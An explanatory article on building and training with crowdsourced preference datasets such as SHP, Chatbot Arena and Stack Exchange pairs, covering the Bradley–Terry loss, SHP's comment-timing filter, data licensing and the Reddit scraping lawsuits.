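# Crowdsourced human preference datasets: collecting, structuring and training on public votes about text

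## What a preference dataset is and what it is used for

A preference dataset records people's choices between texts. Each record holds a question or instruction, two replies, and a label showing which reply people preferred. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use these records to teach a model what people want to read and to rank models against each other. Some judgements come from paid staff and others from crowds, such as readers who upvote answers on a forum or visitors to a public website who put one question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer.

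In November 2021 someone asked r/askculinary, Reddit's forum for cooking questions, "What's the best way to disassemble raspberries?" The poster wanted the individual seeds, had been using tweezers, and had about ten pounds of fruit to get through that weekend. One reply suggested Pectinex, an enzyme cooks use to dissolve the connective tissue of citrus fruit, and wondered whether a shorter soak might free raspberry seeds too. Another reply, posted two seconds earlier, explained that raspberry juice makes a bright stain that fades to almost nothing within weeks, and hoped that a woman with stains on her dress would get lots of nice photos of them before they faded. The enzyme reply ended up with a score of 340 and the stain reply with 166.

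That thread is one of 385,563 records in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP. The question is the *prompt* and the two replies are the *responses*. The *label* is a single digit, here 1, meaning that people preferred the enzyme reply. Prompt, responses and label together make a *preference pair*. The enzyme reply is the *chosen* response and the dye reply is the *rejected* one. SHP also includes the scores that the label is based on. A comment's *net score* is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus 1 that Reddit adds, so 340 means 339 more upvotes than downvotes. Dividing 340 by 166 gives the pair's *score ratio*, 2.05.

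Readers of the thread voted on whichever comments they happened to see, rather than choosing between these two replies. The dataset's makers inferred a preference from the vote totals, using selection rules meant to stop older comments from winning only because more people had seen them. Many readers upvoted the dye reply even though it does not answer the question. The commenter was guessing about the enzyme, and the votes do not show whether the guess was right. Stanford warns in its documentation that the preferred response is not necessarily the more factual one.

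### Why people compare texts instead of grading them

Readers can compare two texts without sharing a grading scale. A harsh reader might give a text five out of ten and a generous one seven, but they can still agree on which of two texts is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an *arena*, a site where visitors compare two anonymous model answers to their own prompt. The paper explains that the site uses comparisons because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set for so many users. The drawback is that a comparison shows a developer only which text is better, whereas a grade is meant to show how good a text is.

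Forum scores are also hard to compare across posts, because a score of 340 may be ordinary under a busy post and unusually high under a quiet one. Scores for two replies to the same post are easier to compare because both replies drew on the same pool of readers.

Many requests also have no single correct answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No program can mark the poems right or wrong, but most people will have an opinion, including people who could not have written either one. Lambert argues that judging is far easier than writing, so comparisons can guide training where good example answers are scarce.

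The rejected response can also be useful in training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, compared training on the better text alone with training on both texts and which one was better. Training on the pairs did far better where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries of an article, but the two methods did about equally well where an answer simply passes or fails, as with code that must pass its tests. One explanation the paper offers is that a model that learns by imitation must either see only the very best examples, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. The quality of forum answers is mostly a matter of degree, so pairs should help there.

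A choice between two texts doesn't record how much better one was, or whether either was good. Some collectors try to keep some of this information. Chatbot Arena has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and Anthropic's early collection used an eight-point scale of preference between the two responses. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

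### From comparisons to scores

A pile of comparisons is awkward to use directly, because a developer usually wants a number for a text that nobody has voted on yet. The standard bridge from one to the other is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

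$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If A scores 1 higher than B, the exponential is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction because only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

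The program that assigns the scores is a *preference model*, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of the next word. Training means adjusting it until its probabilities fit the labels, and the *loss* measures how badly they fit. For one pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled outcome. Askell and colleagues write the same quantity as

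$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

Suppose the preference model scores the enzyme reply 1 point above the dye reply. The enzyme reply is also the one labeled as preferred, so the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the dye reply had been labeled as preferred, the loss would have been $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. The losses for other score gaps are as follows.

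| Score difference | Probability that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The two loss columns always differ by exactly the score difference, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident correct prediction lowers it. This matters for crowd data, where people disagree. If 73% of the labels in a large batch of similar pairs favour one sort of response, a model that scores that sort 1 point higher has an average loss of 0.58. Widening the gap to 3 points raises the average to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both the same score. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual split, so a preference model that minimises it should learn how divided people are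 as well as which side is larger.

A pair's score ratio doesn't reliably estimate this probability, because readers could upvote both comments or neither, and the number who saw each one is unknown. Scores of 340 and 166 therefore don't show that about two in three readers prefer the enzyme reply. The usual loss ignores the ratio, so a pair with a ratio of 2.05 and a pair with a ratio of 1.1 each supply one label.

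Arenas apply the same formula to whole chatbots, with one score per model instead of one per text, and usually rescale the scores. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) multiplies each score by 400/ln 10 and adds 1000, so a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, and a Bradley–Terry difference of 1 becomes about 174 points. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first Chatbot Arena leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena*, a week after the site opened. Vicuna led with 1169 and Koala came second with 1082, a gap of 87 points, which predicts that Vicuna wins about 62% of their decided contests. Those first ratings used the Elo system from chess, which has the same curve but updates the ratings after every game. Later that year the site moved to the Bradley–Terry model, and LMSYS, the group that ran it, reported in an update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that the change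 made the ratings significantly more stable.

The formula makes the strong assumption that every response can be placed on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Human preferences need not follow this pattern. Lambert argues that they shift with framing and can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single score also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. This is less of a problem for ranking chatbots, because Chiang and colleagues can compute valid error margins for the ratings even when the true win rates do not follow the formula. In that case, the ratings are the best summary of the votes on a single scale. A preference model's task is harder because it must score texts that nobody has compared.

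### What the pairs are for

The most direct use of preference pairs is to train a preference model, which can then sort, filter or grade text without asking people for more votes. Its scores can also train a *generator*, the language model that writes the responses, by rewarding it for text that scores well. The preference model is then called a *reward model*. Simpler methods can achieve a similar result. The generator can write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-n sampling), or learn directly from the pairs without a separate preference model (direct preference optimization, DPO). The other use of preference pairs is to compare finished chatbots, as arenas do. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluation by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

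Ranking chatbots requires only a list of which models were compared and which won, but training a preference model also requires the text. In Chatbot Arena's first week, its team released only the list of results, withholding the conversations because of concerns about privacy and toxicity. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a later release by the same group, contains many conversations but no votes. Arena also published a set of 33,000 conversations from its April to June 2023 traffic. Each record includes the model names, the full text and the user's vote, so the set can be used for both ranking and training.

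The team behind compar:IA, the French government's arena, surveyed people who had requested its data (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Of the 25 who answered, 32% used it mostly for training models, 24% for research and 20% for evaluation. The sample is too small to be reliable, but it suggests that a single set of votes is used for several kinds of work, some of which its collectors cannot see.

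### Where the judgements come from

The cheapest crowd judgements to collect are the votes that forum readers have been casting on human-written posts for years, for their own reasons. SHP takes its pairs from 18 subreddits, which are Reddit's topic forums. Each label in such a dataset sums up many votes by people who could see the running score as they voted.

Arenas collect new votes on text written by models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks one, so each label records one person's comparison of two texts. On compar:IA, visitors need no account and get no payment, ranking or badge. Termignon and colleagues take this as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous interest, but the site is also widely used in schools, where students may be voting because a teacher asked them to.

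Organised volunteers are the rarest crowd source. In OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, unpaid contributors wrote prompts and replies and rated one another's work using shared guidelines. Organisers can choose which texts the volunteers judge, which forum and arena operators mostly cannot do. However, organisers have to recruit the volunteers and keep them interested.

Paid annotation is the alternative to all of these. A company hires people, gives them pages of instructions on what counts as helpful or truthful, and checks their work. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and says that much of the first batches is thrown out while buyer and vendor settle what they want. He adds that contracts often restrict the release of the data. Paying annotators gives the company control over what a label means. Reddit voters get no such instructions, so an upvote may mean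 "this is right", "this is funny" or "I like this person".

The sources also differ greatly in how many people provided the labels. The counts below for the last three datasets come from Chiang and colleagues.

| Source | Example | Who wrote the responses | People taking part | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | SHP | Reddit users | Unknown | 385,563 pairs |
| Arena votes | Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 50 models | 90,051 | 243,329 conversations |
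| Organised volunteers | OpenAssistant | Mostly volunteers | 13,500 | 66,497 conversations |
| Paid annotation | Anthropic HH | Models | 143 | 338,704 conversations |

Anthropic's dataset averages nearly 2,400 conversations per person, and Chatbot Arena's averages fewer than three. One annotator's quirks can affect a noticeable share of the data when there are only 143 people, but a developer can train the annotators, measure how consistent they are and drop the careless ones. Chatbot Arena has 90,000 visitors, so no single person's taste has much effect, but most of them leave too few votes to judge their reliability.

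Large-scale use of forum votes for this purpose began at Anthropic in 2021, when Askell and colleagues built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million from Reddit. They trained on these pairs before moving to scarcer human feedback. SHP and Chatbot Arena followed in the first half of 2023, and Chatbot Arena collected 4,700 votes in its first week. In 2025 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba took about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used them to train preference models of up to 72 billion parameters. The French government opened compar:IA in October 2024, and it held more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues drew 137,293 votes on French conversations, each with a clear winner, from its July 2026 release.

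## Choosing a source of votes and getting the right to use it

A team that wants preference pairs can download an existing dataset, build one from a forum's archive, or open an arena and collect votes from visitors. The choice determines whose permission the team needs, who votes, and what kind of text the voters read. Later processing can't change the voters or the kind of text.

| Source | Who votes | What they vote on | Languages | Volume | Main cost |
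|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Members of specialist question-and-answer sites | Human-written answers | Mostly English | About 15 million pairs | Processing the archive |
| Reddit | Anyone with an account | Human-written comments, with some machine-written ones since ChatGPT | Mostly English | 385,563 pairs in SHP | Permission for large-scale access |
| Arenas | Anonymous visitors | Machine-written answers | Whatever visitors write in; mostly French on compar:IA | Over 250,000 votes on compar:IA by February 2026 | Running the models |
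| Organised volunteers | Recruits who follow shared guidelines | Mostly human-written replies in OpenAssistant | Whatever the recruits speak | 66,497 conversations in OpenAssistant | Recruiting people and keeping them interested |
| Paid annotation | Hired staff | Usually machine-written answers | Whatever the client orders | 338,704 conversations in Anthropic HH | About $500,000 for a typical contract |

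Collecting another million forum pairs requires little beyond storage and processing, whereas an arena operator has to generate two model answers to get at most one label. But the operator can target a particular language or audience, while a forum harvester can only use what members wrote.

The responses differ too. Stanford describes the human-written comments in SHP and the machine-written dialogue in Anthropic's HH dataset as very different distributions that can complement each other. Two chatbot answers to the same question are usually both fluent and on topic. Two Reddit comments can differ much more, as in the raspberry thread, so a preference model might predict many forum votes by spotting jokes and irrelevance while learning little about the small differences between two decent answers. A test by the Qwen team suggests that a good deal of what a model learns from forum votes carries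 over to grading chatbots, but that the amount depends heavily on the forum.

### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora compared

Wang and colleagues ran the test to choose the data for WorldPM. They collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, a general question-and-answer site, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each set. For each pair, they randomly drew two responses with different net scores from the same post and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then tested the three models on five benchmarks, sets of pairs with known labels on which guessing would score about 50.

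The benchmarks define a better response differently. PPE-Human uses visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena. PPE-Objective averages scores on five sets of questions about knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions, where an answer is either right or wrong. GPT-4 did most of the labelling for RMB, and people checked its work. RewardBench and RM-Bench both cover chat, reasoning or code, and safety, and include answers with planted flaws.

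| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored higher than the models trained on the other two forums on every benchmark. Its lead over the Reddit model ranged from 2.7 points on PPE-Objective to 17.2 on RMB. The Reddit model agreed with arena visitors on only 55.1% of pairs, not much better than guessing. The Stack Exchange model agreed on 62.8%, which is 2.6 points better than ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter preference model released earlier by other researchers. So votes on human-written answers can help predict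 votes on machine-written ones.

Surprisingly, a model trained on pairs from only Stack Exchange's mathematics board averaged 71.6 over the five benchmarks, against 71.7 for the model trained on pairs from the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer between subjects. One plausible explanation is that mathematics voters reward answers that address the question, skip no steps and contain no errors, and that answers with those qualities also win comparisons about other subjects.

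Wang and colleagues also tested transfer between the sources. They added HelpSteer2, a dataset that trained annotators labelled, then trained one model on each of the four sources and had it predict the preferences in the other three. The Stack Exchange model generalised best among the forums, and the team then used Stack Exchange alone for its full training run.

Stanford warns SHP users that a model trained on r/askculinary will do poorly at predicting votes in an unrelated subreddit such as r/askcarguys. This seems to contradict the mathematics result, but the two findings can both hold if the general skill of recognising a correct or complete answer transfers and local taste does not. Wang and colleagues were mostly testing that skill, whereas Stanford was fine-tuning smaller models to predict forum votes, which also reflect a community's own tastes and in-jokes. A team that wants to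 predict votes in one community should therefore still collect pairs from that community.

The test also doesn't settle how good Reddit data can be. Drawing two responses at random is a looser rule than SHP's, which also compares when the two comments appeared, and Wang and colleagues did not include SHP in the comparison. A narrower choice of subreddits might help as well. Stanford applied four criteria when it picked the 18 in SHP:

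- The subreddit had at least 100,000 subscribers.
- Its posts were likely to ask a question or give an instruction.
- Its members valued responses for being helpful.
- Comments needed some objective basis, instead of resting entirely on personal experience.

The last criterion admitted r/askscience and excluded r/AskAmericans, but the list still includes r/changemyview, where people argue about opinions, and r/asksciencefiction, where they answer questions about invented worlds. The subjects are also unevenly represented. The cooking and baking subreddits supply a quarter of all the pairs, while r/asksocialscience supplies less than 1%.

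### Fewer questions and more machine-written text

Stack Exchange's advantage is its archive, because its largest site, the programming site Stack Overflow, has almost stopped growing. People posted 1,336,266 questions there in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Monthly questions fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. These counts leave out deleted questions, and older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the real fall is probably slightly steeper.

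The existing archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, or 1.5 answers per question. At that rate, the 12,322 questions from the first seven months of 2026 would get about 18,000 answers. Only a question with at least two differently scored answers yields a pair, so collecting the new data would add almost nothing to the 15 million pairs the Qwen team already had.

The questions people still post are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) uses an AI model to sort 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before generative AI tools arrived to about 6.7% three years later. Recent posts would therefore give a preference model few examples of simple things explained well, which is a large part of what people ask chatbots for.

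Smaller sites in the network are losing questions as well. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the yearly number of questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for developers who work with that blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. The paper also reports an earlier loss of experts. Members with a reputation score of 10,000 or more wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022. Chatbots can't explain that drop because it happened before they arrived, but a collector would still find fewer experienced members writing answers.

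Reddit has held up much better. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is a less likely substitute. Between the six months from December 2021 and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Because the study covers only ChatGPT's first six months, it is better evidence against a sudden collapse than against a slow decline.

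Machines may be writing some of a forum's posts even if the number of posts holds steady. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched for machine-written text in nine million long comments posted to 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They flagged only comments that their detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. Flagged comments were rare overall, but they reached 8.46% of long comments in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.33% in r/askscience, one of SHP's sources, in July 2023. At 6.33%, about one in eight randomly drawn pairs of long comments would include at least one machine-written comment.

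La Cava and colleagues found that these comments earned net scores comparable to those of human comments, so a minimum score would let most of them through.

Ibrahim and Zaki found less cause for concern when they compared average detector scores in 2021–2022 with those in 2024–2025. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, while comments showed no such extra rise. This comparison would miss any increase common to both groups. Ibrahim and Zaki also found that Fast-DetectGPT, the detector behind La Cava and colleagues' figures, could not reliably distinguish machine-written comments from human ones. However, their sample included much shorter comments, and detectors do worse on short text. The true share of AI-written comments on Reddit in recent years is uncertain.

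A cut-off date is the simplest protection against machine-written text. SHP takes only posts made before 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of SHP's text should be human-written. Running a detector over newer comments is riskier, because detectors are more likely to mistake the work of non-native English writers for machine text, which would remove a disproportionate share of their comments. Some machine-written text may do little harm to a preference model that will judge chatbots, but it matters if the dataset is meant to record what people think of human writing.

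### Who owns a post and what the terms allow

The person who writes a forum post normally owns its copyright, and the site holds a licence. According to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, Reddit's user agreement lets members keep ownership while giving Reddit a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable licence that it can pass on to others. Because the licence is non-exclusive, members could also give permission directly to a dataset's makers, but it isn't realistic to ask everyone who wrote one of several hundred thousand comments.

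Reddit gives outsiders far weaker rights to posts than it gets from its members. Stanford collected SHP under the terms for Reddit's API, the interface through which programs request data. Those terms granted a licence to "copy and display" posts. Reddit could revoke the licence, and the recipient could not pass it on. On that wording, any permission Stanford had did not extend to the people who later downloaded SHP. Stanford had no written agreement with Reddit, and it accepts no responsibility for what others do with the data. In 2023 Reddit tightened the terms so that they gave no right to train AI models on members' posts without the rights holders' permission.

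Stack Exchange contributors publish their posts under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, in version 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0 depending on the date, as PPC Land notes. Anyone can copy and adapt the posts, even commercially, if they credit the author and release adapted material under the same licence. A dataset builder should therefore keep each answer's author, link and date. Whether a trained model counts as adapted material is an open legal question. In 2024 Stack Exchange also began asking people who download its full archive to agree not to train large language models on it, which the Creative Commons licence does not require. Of the three forums, Stack Exchange still offers a small team the best test results and the clearest permission to publish what it builds.

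### Paid access and Reddit's lawsuits

For years, many researchers got their Reddit data from Pushshift, an independent archive that regularly published copies of the whole site. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023 and later restored it only for approved moderators. Old copies kept circulating, and a successor called Arctic Shift continued collecting data, which Ibrahim and Zaki used to sample posts and comments up to November 2025. Recent Reddit data is therefore still obtainable, but using it is legally riskier than when Pushshift was open.

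Reddit has licensed its data for training to OpenAI and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. The Google deal dates from February 2024, and Rijo puts it at $60 million. A university group can't pay a price like that. In one recent quarter Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing and $549 million from advertising. Reddit has also restricted access for non-profits. In June 2024 it promised that organisations such as the Internet Archive could go on copying its pages, but it cut the Archive off in August 2025, according to a court filing that Rijo describes.

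Reddit has also sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without a deal. It sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots copied posts to train its chatbot, Claude. Reddit's five claims under California law include breach of contract and trespass on its servers, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic argued that the case was really a copyright dispute and moved it to federal court. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

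Thompson's order decides only which court will hear the case. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. The choice of court still matters to anyone who builds datasets. Fair use, the doctrine that lets people copy some protected work without permission, is a defence against copyright claims but not against claims for breach of contract. If Reddit wins its contract claim, scraping the site could be unlawful even where copyright law would have allowed it.

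In the second lawsuit, filed in October 2025, Reddit accuses the AI search company Perplexity of obtaining posts through three data-scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which collected them from Google's results pages. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated visitors off those pages. Reddit argues that evading SearchGuard broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work.

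On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment but let the core of the case continue, including an accusation that Perplexity and the scrapers conspired, which Reddit still has to prove. SerpApi filed antitrust counterclaims in August. The case was still active in mid-November, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit, as Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports.

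Google's similar lawsuit against SerpApi has gone worse. A different judge dismissed part of it for good in July 2026 and the rest on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Engelmayer distinguished the two cases because Google had said only in general terms that it held licences for copyrighted material, whereas Reddit pointed to a contract with Google that expressly bans some uses of its data, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*. Trial courts' early rulings differ, so a dataset builder can't yet assume that copying public search results is safe.

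Reddit argues that AI companies profit from its communities while evading its protections and ignoring its rules. Ben Lee, its chief legal officer, has accused them of fuelling an "industrial-scale 'data laundering' economy". Automated copying also puts a load on Reddit's servers, and a company that has paid for a licence has reason to object if its rivals take the same posts for free. Reddit also says it can't keep its privacy promises to members if it doesn't know who holds copies of their posts.

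The first argument for open access is about ownership. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, points out that Reddit's members hold the copyright in their posts, and argues that tolls aimed at AI companies also lock everyone else out. Perplexity similarly complains that Reddit controls pages it doesn't own, though Perplexity has a commercial interest in the matter. Researchers can make a stronger argument from their own work. Stanford notes that researchers widely use datasets scraped from Reddit, and both studies of machine-written text on Reddit relied on independent archives. If Reddit alone decided who could see its data at scale, outsiders would struggle to check how much of it people had written. This is a good argument for giving researchers access, but a weaker one for letting companies train commercial models without paying.

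### Posts that people delete

Members who delete a post usually expect it to disappear. When Stanford collected SHP, it left out comments from accounts that no longer existed, and Ibrahim and Zaki dropped deleted and removed items from their text samples. Neither step helps someone who deletes a comment after the dataset is released. If whoever wrote the raspberry-enzyme reply deleted it from Reddit today, it would stay in every downloaded copy of SHP.

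Some of SHP's other subjects are more sensitive. It contains 7,219 pairs from r/askdocs, where people describe medical problems, and 23,287 from r/legaladvice. The records omit usernames but include post and comment IDs, which a reader can use to find the original thread. Reddit makes privacy part of its case against Anthropic, alleging that the company interfered with Reddit's promises to its members. A licence can require the buyer to remove content that members delete, which a scraper has not agreed to do.

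The IDs also let a maintainer who still has access to Reddit look up each comment, remove the deleted ones from the dataset and publish a new version. This doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded or models already trained on the text. On Stack Exchange, the Creative Commons licence still applies after a post is deleted, so people who already have a copy can keep using it under the licence's terms. Privacy law may still give the author a separate right to have personal details removed.

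## Turning forum votes into preference pairs

A forum archive holds comments with their scores and posting times. To make preference pairs from it, a dataset builder has to decide which comments to compare and when a higher score is good evidence that readers preferred one comment to another.

The obvious method is to take two comments under the same post and label the higher-scoring one as preferred, but the two comments rarely had the same audience. Nearly everyone who opens a thread can see a comment posted in its first few minutes, while a comment posted four hours later misses the readers who have already left. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, compared Reddit replies to the same message and found that early replies tended to get more upvotes and more replies. If an early comment has 40 points and a later one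 has 12, readers may have liked the early one more, or three times as many readers may have seen it.

### The later comment has to win

An earlier comment has more time to collect votes, so its higher score may reflect exposure rather than quality. Stanford's SHP dataset therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, since extra exposure is unlikely to explain its lead.

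Suppose four people comment on a post at 09:00, 09:20, 10:05 and 13:00, and their comments end up with scores of 40, 12, 55 and 18. The four comments make six possible pairs.

| Earlier comment | Later comment | Result under SHP's rule | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, 40 points | 09:20, 12 points | Dropped | |
| 09:00, 40 points | 10:05, 55 points | 55 preferred to 40 | 1.4 |
| 09:00, 40 points | 13:00, 18 points | Dropped | |
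| 09:20, 12 points | 10:05, 55 points | 55 preferred to 12 | 4.6 |
| 09:20, 12 points | 13:00, 18 points | 18 preferred to 12 | 1.5 |
| 10:05, 55 points | 13:00, 18 points | Dropped | |

Three pairs survive. A builder who also wants a score ratio of at least 2 keeps only one of them, 55 over 12.

The dropped pairs may still be correct. Readers may well have liked the 55-point comment more than the 18-point one, but it also had nearly three more hours to collect votes. Stanford drops half the thread's pairs so that the remaining labels are more reliable.

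Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can never be a chosen response and the last can never be a rejected one, unless two comments share a timestamp. In the example, the 40-point comment appears only as a rejected response and the 18-point comment only as a chosen one. The preference model isn't given the posting times, but people who comment late have often read the earlier answers and may correct or add to them. A model could therefore learn to reward text that reads like a late reply, whether or not it is better.

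A later comment does not always have fewer readers. A thread can reach its largest audience hours after it opens, for instance when it appears on Reddit's front page, and a comment posted just before then misses few readers. The rule also doesn't correct for herding, in which readers vote with a majority they can already see.

Stanford's documentation contains a mistake that could mislead anyone rebuilding the dataset from it. The introduction gives the rule as above, but the numbered list of conditions reverses it, stating that the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other. The records match the introduction. Each one stores how many seconds after the rejected comment the chosen one appeared, and this number is never negative. In the raspberry record, the enzyme reply came two seconds after the dye reply. A builder who followed the numbered list would collect 40 over 12, 40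 over 18 and 55 over 18 from the invented thread, which are exactly the pairs in which exposure might explain the higher score.

### SHP's other filters

Stanford also requires a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment. Because Reddit adds 1 to every net score, a comment with a score of 1 may have no votes, and its low score may only mean that nobody read it. The comment minimum also prevents dividing by zero or a negative score, which would make the score ratio meaningless.

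The drawback is that SHP contains no comments with more downvotes than upvotes. Its rejected responses are all comments that people mildly liked, so a preference model trained on SHP gets little training in recognising answers that a community considers plainly bad. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, allowed a reply with more downvotes than upvotes to be the rejected response in a pair, but not the preferred one.

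Several filters concern who wrote the text and whether it changed:

- The post has to be a piece of text, not a link to another page. Voters on a link are often reacting to something that the record wouldn't contain.
- Stanford leaves out edited posts, presumably because early commenters may have been answering a different version of the question.
- Neither comment can come from the person who wrote the post. Original posters mostly reply to thank people or add details, and readers don't judge those replies as answers.
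- Neither comment can come from a moderator. Moderators often post rules and warnings, and their votes may reflect how people feel about the rule.
- Stanford also excludes moderators' posts, anything from deleted accounts and posts that Reddit marks as adult.

Stanford states the editing rule only for posts. If someone rewrote a comment after most of the votes were in, the dataset would pair the new text with votes on the old text.

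The number of possible pairs in a thread grows roughly with the square of the number of comments, so 50 comments make 1,225 pairs and 500 would make 124,750. Since a small share of posts attracts most of the comments, a few huge threads could dominate the dataset. Stanford therefore collected at most 50 comments per post. The timing rule and the minimum scores then cut the number of pairs per post well below 1,225.

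Reddit makes it very hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in any subreddit, so Stanford took each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search function to look for the 25 most similar posts to each. After removing duplicates, it had up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. This method ties the dataset to popular posts and others like them, so a question that drew only a few comments has little chance of appearing.

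SHP draws on at most 7,500 posts from each of its 18 subreddits and contains 385,563 pairs, an average of more than 2.8 per post searched. The yield ranges from 3,041 pairs in r/asksocialscience to 62,888 in r/askengineers. r/askhistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources, supplied only 3,541. Strict moderation probably explains part of this low yield, since removing weak answers leaves fewer to compare.

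Stanford NLP later extended the method to Stack Exchange in *SHP-2*, which has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, according to a reposted copy of its documentation. For the Stack Exchange part, Stanford loosened the minimum scores and allowed answers with negative scores, reasoning that voters there usually downvote answers for being wrong, not for being offensive.

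### Recipes that ignore posting times

Anthropic did not use posting times when it built its forum pairs. For Stack Exchange, Askell and colleagues converted each answer's upvotes to a score on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\left(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\right) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer with negative votes got a score of −1. Two answers with different scores were then picked from each question, and questions with no such pair were skipped.

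On this scale, doubling an answer's votes adds about 1 to its score, so a ten-vote lead matters much more between answers with few votes than between answers with many. If the four comments in the invented thread were Stack Exchange answers with 40, 12, 55 and 18 upvotes, they would score 5, 4, 6 and 4. The answers with 12 and 18 upvotes would tie, leaving five of the six pairs eligible. The rounding makes the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's recipe would give different scores to 55 and 40 upvotes but the same score to 18 and 12, even though 18 is 50% more than 12 and 55 is only about 38% more than 40.

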